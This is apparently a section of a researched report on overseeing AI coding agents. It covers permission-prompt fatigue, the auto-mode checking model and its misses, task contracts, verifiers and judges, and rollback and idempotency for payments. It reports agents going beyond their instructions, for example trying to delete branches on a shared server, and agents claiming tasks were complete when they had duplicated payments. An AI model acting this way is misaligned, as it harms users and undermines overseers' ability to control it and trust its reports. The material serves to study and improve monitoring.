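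Anthropic had a research company run this test with 1,053 paid professional testers. They knew they were in a coding study but not what it was measuring. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary prompt, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, since it was replacing the prompts with an automated check. But the decline over a session is hard to explain without fatigue, and people's behaviour outside the study also suggests that they tire of the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to skip the prompts for certain commands. The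 Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises with experience.

People are more critical when they have fewer and larger decisions to make. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some users may have preferred a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger. Still, the gap suggests that a company should save its employees' attention for the few decisions that matter most, such as approving a plan or a permanent change.

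Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, has another model check most of the risky actions before they run. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a bad action. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

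Anthropic tested an earlier version of auto mode on its own employees' work. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In one incident of the kind auto mode is supposed to block, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of code, and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server when the user may have meant only the local ones.

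In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model had recognised the danger but treated a loosely related request as permission. A vague instruction can therefore mislead the checker as well as the agent. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much higher miss rate, 81%, in a test of deliberately ambiguous maintenance jobs. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

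### The database job as a contract

The request to "clean up the customer database" could become the following contract for merging duplicates.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Merge records that share an email address if they describe the same person |
| Invariants | Every order still belongs to a customer, and the number of orders stays the same |
| Permitted actions | Read any table in a copy of the database, and merge two customer records |
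| Budget | 300 merges and 1,000 steps |
| Test of completion | The agent has either merged every such pair or listed it for a person, and the invariants hold |

Three rules would enforce most of it:

1. **Access.** The agent's login works only on the copy. It can read every table, but the only tool that changes anything is one for merging two records.
2. **Check before each merge.** The tool refuses unless the two records share an email address. It moves the orders to the record that will remain before it deletes the other one.
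3. **Budget.** The harness stops the run after 300 merges or 1,000 steps, whichever comes first, and reports to the employee.

These rules apply even if the agent loses track of them or attempts something they forbid. They stop some mistakes completely, limit others and have no effect on the rest.

| Mistake | What the rules do |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to change the live database | The access rule prevents it |
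| It decides to delete inactive accounts | It has no tool for this |
| It tries to delete a duplicate without moving the orders | The merge tool moves them first |
| It treats blank email addresses as a match and merges unrelated customers | The check lets this through, but the budget stops it at 300 merges |
| It merges a married couple who share an email address | Nothing stops it |
| It keeps an old phone number and discards the current one | Nothing stops it |

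The blank addresses are a mistake in the check, which its author can easily fix by excluding them. The married couple is a harder problem. Suppose the agent merges 300 pairs and 2% of them are really two different people. Six customers then have their records wrongly merged into someone else's, although the agent has used only permitted actions and stayed within its budget. The completion test also passes, because it checks that the agent has dealt with every pair, not that it chose correctly.

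A stricter check could require both the name and the email address to match. This would protect most couples, but it would miss duplicates where the person's name is spelt differently. Neither check would find duplicates with different email addresses.

The employee still has to decide whether to apply the merges to the live database. Reviewing one list at the end is better than answering 300 separate prompts, but people get tired of long lists too. The harness could put pairs with different names or phone numbers at the top, so the employee sees the most doubtful merges first.

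## How can an agent's work be checked and undone, and does that help?

Checking an agent's work helps most when the check brings in evidence the agent hasn't used, such as a test result or a fresh look at the database. Asking a model to reconsider its own answer is less dependable, except on problems where an answer is easy to check. People can often restore files and data, but they can't take back a payment an agent has already sent, and a careless retry may send it twice.

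### Can a model correct itself?

The easiest check is to have the model review its own answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models struggled to fix their reasoning this way without outside feedback. The review sometimes made results worse, since a model that can't identify wrong answers may change right ones.

Part of the difficulty is finding the error. *AhaPro* (2026) cites evidence that models correct their reasoning better when told where the mistake is. It adds that a model may find a better answer but fail to adopt it.

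Newer models do more of this checking and correcting before they answer. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that even models without special reasoning training could recover within the same reply when researchers planted errors in their reasoning. Developers have also used reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves.

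*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer without outside help and then revised it. The table compares two kinds of question. The logic puzzles ask for a set of true-or-false values that satisfies a list of conditions, which is hard to find but easy to check. The expert questions are multiple-choice items from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of knowledge and reasoning.

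| Model | Logic puzzles, first answer | Logic puzzles, revised | Expert questions, first answer | Expert questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 11.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 13.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 16.5% | 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 for puzzles, 2.5 for questions) | 97.0% | 100% | 34.2% | 35.4% |

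On the puzzles, the second look turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases. On the expert questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers but changed 9.3% from right to wrong, so the changes almost cancelled out.

The old finding is therefore too pessimistic for problems with checkable answers. But Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with other uses of the extra computation, such as answering several times and taking a vote, so some of the gain may come just from a second attempt.

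Open-ended work is less like the logic puzzles than like the word game Codenames, where a clue can be better or worse but not simply correct. In that game, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored slightly lower. An agent reviewing its plan to "clean up the customer database" also has no list of conditions to check the plan against.

### Outside checks, from strongest to weakest

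An executable test is the strongest check where one exists, because its result doesn't depend on the agent's own assessment. For example, a script can confirm that every order still belongs to a customer. But a test covers only what its author thought of. Chen and colleagues report that a substantial share of successes on SWE-bench, a standard set of software repair tasks, reflect weak tests or leaked training data instead of real repairs.

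A test result also applies only to the version tested. If an agent tests a merge script on a copy of the database and then tidies the script before running it on the live database, the earlier pass proves little. The harness can prevent this by running only the version that passed.

Many of an agent's beliefs have no ready-made test, but the agent can check the environment again before acting on them. It has to choose a query that could prove it wrong. In the earlier example of accounts with no login date, rereading the login column would only confirm the agent's mistake, but checking for recent orders could reveal that the customers are active.

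A harness can also require a source for each fact before storing it. An agent could then record "212 pairs merged" only with a reference to the query that counted them. Wang and colleagues also recommend storing when the agent observed the fact, how certain it was and which conclusions depend on it. If the fact changes, the harness can cancel those conclusions too. These records should keep "not checked" from becoming "verified" in a summary, but an agent can still misread a genuine source.

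Using another model as a judge is usually the weakest of these checks, because the judge can also make mistakes. It is also the most widely usable check, since it can assess requirements that nobody has turned into a test, such as whether a report answers the question. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 55 software development tasks in which a judge that inspected the intermediate files did better than an ordinary model judge and was about as reliable as the study's human evaluation.

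### A planner with a strict verifier

LLM-Modulo, a 2024 design from Kambhampati's group, builds planning around an outside check. It works in a loop:

1. A language model proposes a plan.
2. A separate verifier checks the plan against a formal description of the actions and the goal.
3. If the plan fails, the verifier returns a criticism, such as "step 3 deletes a customer who still has orders".
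4. The model uses the criticism to propose another plan, until one passes or the system reaches a limit.

A sound verifier never accepts an invalid plan, so the model's skill affects how many attempts the system needs but not whether an accepted plan is valid. If each proposal has an independent 20% chance of being valid, the chance that at least one of ten is valid is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Useful criticism should raise that chance, though a model that repeats the same mistake would lower it.

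This guarantee covers only what is in the formal description. The verifier will apply a bad definition of an inactive account as strictly as a good one, as would the classical planner that Daneshi and colleagues put in charge of agents.

### Why a judge needs its own evidence

Suppose an agent reports that it merged 300 pairs of duplicate customer records and confirmed that each pair belonged to the same person. A judge that sees only this report can catch inconsistent totals, but it would have to read the two records in pair 41 to discover that they belonged to a married couple.

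Using a different model as the judge doesn't solve this if both models rely on the same summary. Pan and colleagues note that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so using the same model as the judge adds another problem.

If two judges each miss 20% of errors independently, only 4% get past both. But if the second judge misses 75% of the errors that the first one missed, 15% get past both. So the value of a second judge depends on how many of the first judge's misses it catches, which its average accuracy doesn't measure.

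Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study of models that approve payments, in which counting independent sources of evidence worked better than counting votes. At the same level of safety, the source-based rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-based rule blocked 7.4%.

### Missed errors and false alarms

A verifier can fail by accepting a wrong result or by rejecting a right one. Suppose an agent merges 1,000 pairs of customer records and 20 of the merges are wrong. One verifier reads both records in each pair and catches 80% of the wrong merges. Another reads only the agent's summary of each merge and catches 20%. Both also wrongly flag 5% of the correct merges.

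| | No judge | Judge reads the summary | Judge reads the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong merges caught | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong merges missed | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Correct merges flagged | 0 | 49 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | None | 8% | 25% |
| Share of all merges judged correctly | 98% | 93.5% | 94.7% |

Accepting every merge gives the highest overall accuracy, because nearly all the merges are correct. The better judge is still worth having, since it reduces the number of customers with wrongly merged records from 20 to four. Someone choosing a judge should check what share of the agent's errors it accepts, because a judge can have high overall accuracy and still accept many of them.

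The 49 false alarms also cause problems. Three out of four flagged merges are fine, so a person reviewing them may start approving them without looking. If the agent instead reverses every flagged merge automatically, it will put 49 duplicates back.

False alarms become a bigger problem as agents improve. If only two merges in 1,000 were wrong, the better judge would still flag about 50 correct ones, and only about 3% of its flags would be real errors. A more reliable agent therefore needs a judge with fewer false alarms, or people will stop trusting the judge.

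### Which checks could have caught 95 failures?

Wang and colleagues estimated which controls could have helped in the 95 failed runs they studied. For each run, the model that annotated the record listed every control that would have detected the problem and could have acted on it, then chose the most direct one.

| Control | Could have reached the problem | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads evidence the agent did not use | 74% of runs | 11 runs |
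| Task contract fixed at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 runs |
| A source for each stored fact | 38% | 20 runs |
| Tests | 21% | 8 runs |

Tests are the strongest kind of check, but they rank low here, probably because most of the runs involved research questions that the agent had no test for. Requiring sources was most often the direct remedy because a quarter of the failures began with an invented fact.

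Restoring the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 runs. In another 56, the agent would probably have followed the same faulty plan, task description or stopping rule again. A checkpoint also doesn't detect mistakes, so something else has to do that and trigger the restore.

Like the estimate for contracts, all these figures come from judging old records, not from rerunning the agents. The 74% measures how often a judge would have had evidence to find, but it might miss much of that evidence, as models did when Rahman and colleagues asked them to locate the first mistake in completed runs.

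### Testing a harness with an auditor

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, ran agents with and without a system that uses several of these checks. The system, from Alibaba, gives a model three separate roles:

- The manager keeps a record of the requirements, files and known facts, and sets one subtask at a time. It can't operate the computer.
- The executor carries out the subtask, starting with a fresh context each time.
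- The auditor inspects the result with tools that can't change it. It sees the executor's report but has to base its findings on the files or screen.

The manager can mark a requirement complete only if the auditor's evidence supports it. In one document-editing task, the instructions required the agent to apply heading styles in LibreOffice. The plain agent edited the file directly instead, so it scored zero even though the headings looked right. With the new harness, the executor applied the styles in LibreOffice, the auditor confirmed the underlying style of all 15 headings, and the score rose to 0.89 out of 1.

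| Test | Model | Success in the comparison system | Success with LongHorizon-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench, 114 tasks that mix desktop and command-line work | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0, 108 long desktop tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| 34 of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% |

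The first two comparisons are the most useful because both versions ran the same model in Claude Code. On OSWorld, the new system could run commands as well as use the screen, while the comparison agent could use only the screen, which may explain much of the gain.

Ma and colleagues did not test the system with individual parts removed, so their results don't show how much the auditor contributed and how much came from smaller subtasks, fresh contexts or extra attempts. On WeaveBench, the new system used 2.3 times as many tokens. On Terminal-Bench, it used 24% fewer and still did better, so a larger token budget can't explain that gain.

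The harness helped most where the auditor could check whether the work was done. On Terminal-Bench, successful system administration runs rose from 16 to 24 out of 27, while successful mathematics runs fell from 11 to 9 out of 12, a very small sample. With Claude Opus 4.7 on OSWorld, scores rose on 17 tasks and fell on 10. Opus scored zero with the harness on two tasks it had completed perfectly in the comparison system.

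Ma and colleagues found that the harness could still fail when the test of success was hidden or the task had several plausible meanings. If the manager misread such a task, the auditor could approve a "confidently verified wrong answer", because separating the roles doesn't help when all three start from the same misunderstanding.

Trying to repair a run can also harm it. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which the same intervention rescued some runs and disrupted others. More runs succeeded when a separate component decided whether to intervene.

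### What a restore leaves behind

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's context, and sometimes of the files and programs it is using. Rollback means returning to that copy. A compensating action is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as refunding a wrong charge.

Rollback works best when the saved copy includes everything that changed. If an agent wrongly merges customer records in the live database and someone notices a week later, restoring the old backup would also erase a week of new orders. The company would instead have to separate the merged records one by one, which is possible only if it kept the originals.

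Restoring an agent from a checkpoint does not reverse a payment, because the checkpoint doesn't include the bank's records. It can even cause a second payment. If the harness saves a checkpoint, the agent pays a supplier, and the harness crashes, the agent's context still shows the invoice as unpaid after the restore, so the agent pays it again. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study of five agent frameworks that demonstrated a double payment after a rollback.

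The bank may not recognise the second request as a repeat. An ordinary program would resend exactly the same request, but a model writes a new one and may change the description or reference number.

Several experimental systems from 2026 try to deal with this. Cordon holds outgoing actions in a queue until it has checked them together, so the agent can still cancel an email or payment that hasn't left. ACRFence logs actions that can't be undone and checks the log after a restore. Planarian records a compensating action for each change to an outside system and runs these actions during a rollback.

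Compensation also has limits. A refund can fail, and even a successful one may come after the first charge has overdrawn the customer's account. An agent can compensate for an email only by sending another one.

### How a retry can pay twice

The same problem can occur without a crash. For example, an agent may request a payment and get a timeout instead of a reply. The request may have been lost, the payment may have gone through and only the confirmation was lost, or the request may still be in progress.

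Checking the account before trying again resolves the first two cases. If the payment is there, the agent stops, and if the request was lost, the agent sends it again. In the third case, the agent finds no payment, sends another request, and both go through.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking alone can't guarantee that an agent makes a payment exactly once. An agent can't tell a lost request from a delayed one by checking until the delayed one takes effect. If the agent always completes the task when a request is lost, it must eventually send the request again. It will therefore also resend a request that is delayed for long enough, and pay twice when the original takes effect.

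Waiting works if the longest possible delay is known, but few services publish that limit. If a request can take up to Δ seconds and the account list can be up to λ seconds out of date, the agent can safely check Δ + λ seconds after the timeout.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request. The service carries out at most one request per key, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the original result. The agent can safely repeat the request until it gets an answer. Some actions don't need a key because repeating them has no further effect. For example, setting a customer's credit to $20 twice leaves it at $20, while adding $20 twice gives the customer $20 too much.

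Li tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on simulated tasks such as billing customers and announcing software releases. The agents had instructions to perform every action exactly once. When only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated an action in just 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before retrying. When the original request was still in progress, they duplicated an action in 56% of runs.

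In a further experiment, Li gave four of the models services that accepted a key for every action that needed one.

| What went wrong | Runs with a duplicate, ordinary services | Runs with a duplicate, keys available everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| The action worked, but the reply timed out | 9% | 4% |
| The action worked, but the service reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| A batch of actions stopped halfway | 25% | 0% |
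| The request was still in progress | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent sent its first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". When a request was still in progress and the agent reused its original key, none of 432 retries caused a duplicate. A harness could prevent both errors by assigning the keys itself.

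Waiting was a poor substitute for keys when delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours. When the agent had to wait an hour before checking, 84% of runs were exactly right, but the average run took 50 minutes. When the harness attached keys to every action, 94% were right and the average run took 1.5 minutes.

Being able to check can also give an agent false confidence. Among actions without a key, the strongest models duplicated about 30% of those they could look up afterwards, compared with 13% of those they couldn't. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a human operator, who knew what had happened. Across the study, agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated something, so a company can't rely on their reports to find the extra payments.

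### Recovery depends on when the fault strikes

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery by running each task twice, once normally and once with a fault, to separate agents that couldn't recover from agents that couldn't do the task at all. In the main experiment, two small Llama models completed 84% of tasks normally. After a lost confirmation, they recovered in only 47% of the cases they could otherwise complete.

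The simplest method caused duplicates in 53% of runs, far above the 0.5% that Li found for strong models after a lost confirmation. The main reason is probably that UndoBench's harness automatically repeated any failed call up to three times, whereas Li's agents could check first. When Li added similar automatic retries, the share of runs with every action done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Even a careful model can't prevent duplicates if its harness retries calls without the model's knowledge.

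Sah and colleagues also tested two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, with faults occurring at different moments. The table shows the models' recovery rates on four tasks that each involved several changes.

| When the fault struck | Retry immediately | Check, then retry |
|---|---|---|
| Before anything changed | 77% | 77% |
| After some of the changes | 0% | 26% |
| After all the changes, before the confirmation | 43% | 75% |

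When nothing had changed yet, checking made no difference because repeating the action was safe anyway. Checking helped greatly when all the changes had gone through. When only some had, it let the agent recover in only one of the four tasks, a cloud deployment where the agent could see the half-finished work and continue from there. In another task, a leftover lock file blocked further changes, and the agent's retry procedure had no step for removing it. To recover from a partial change, an agent needs both a way to see what happened and a permitted way to repair it.

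Sah and colleagues then ran all 12 test tasks with services that recognised repeated requests. The two newer models' recovery rate after a lost confirmation rose from 33% to 97%, with no duplicates. The agents had also sent keys in the 33% condition, but most of the services ignored them.

UndoBench's results support preventing duplicates more than repairing them afterwards, because the study did not compare ways of undoing work. Sah and colleagues left out checkpoints, which can't take a snapshot of an outside payment service, and compensating actions, because the test services had none prepared.

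Keys also don't help when the action is wrong. If an agent misreads "refund the unhappy customers" and refunds everyone who left a review, the keys only prevent duplicate refunds.
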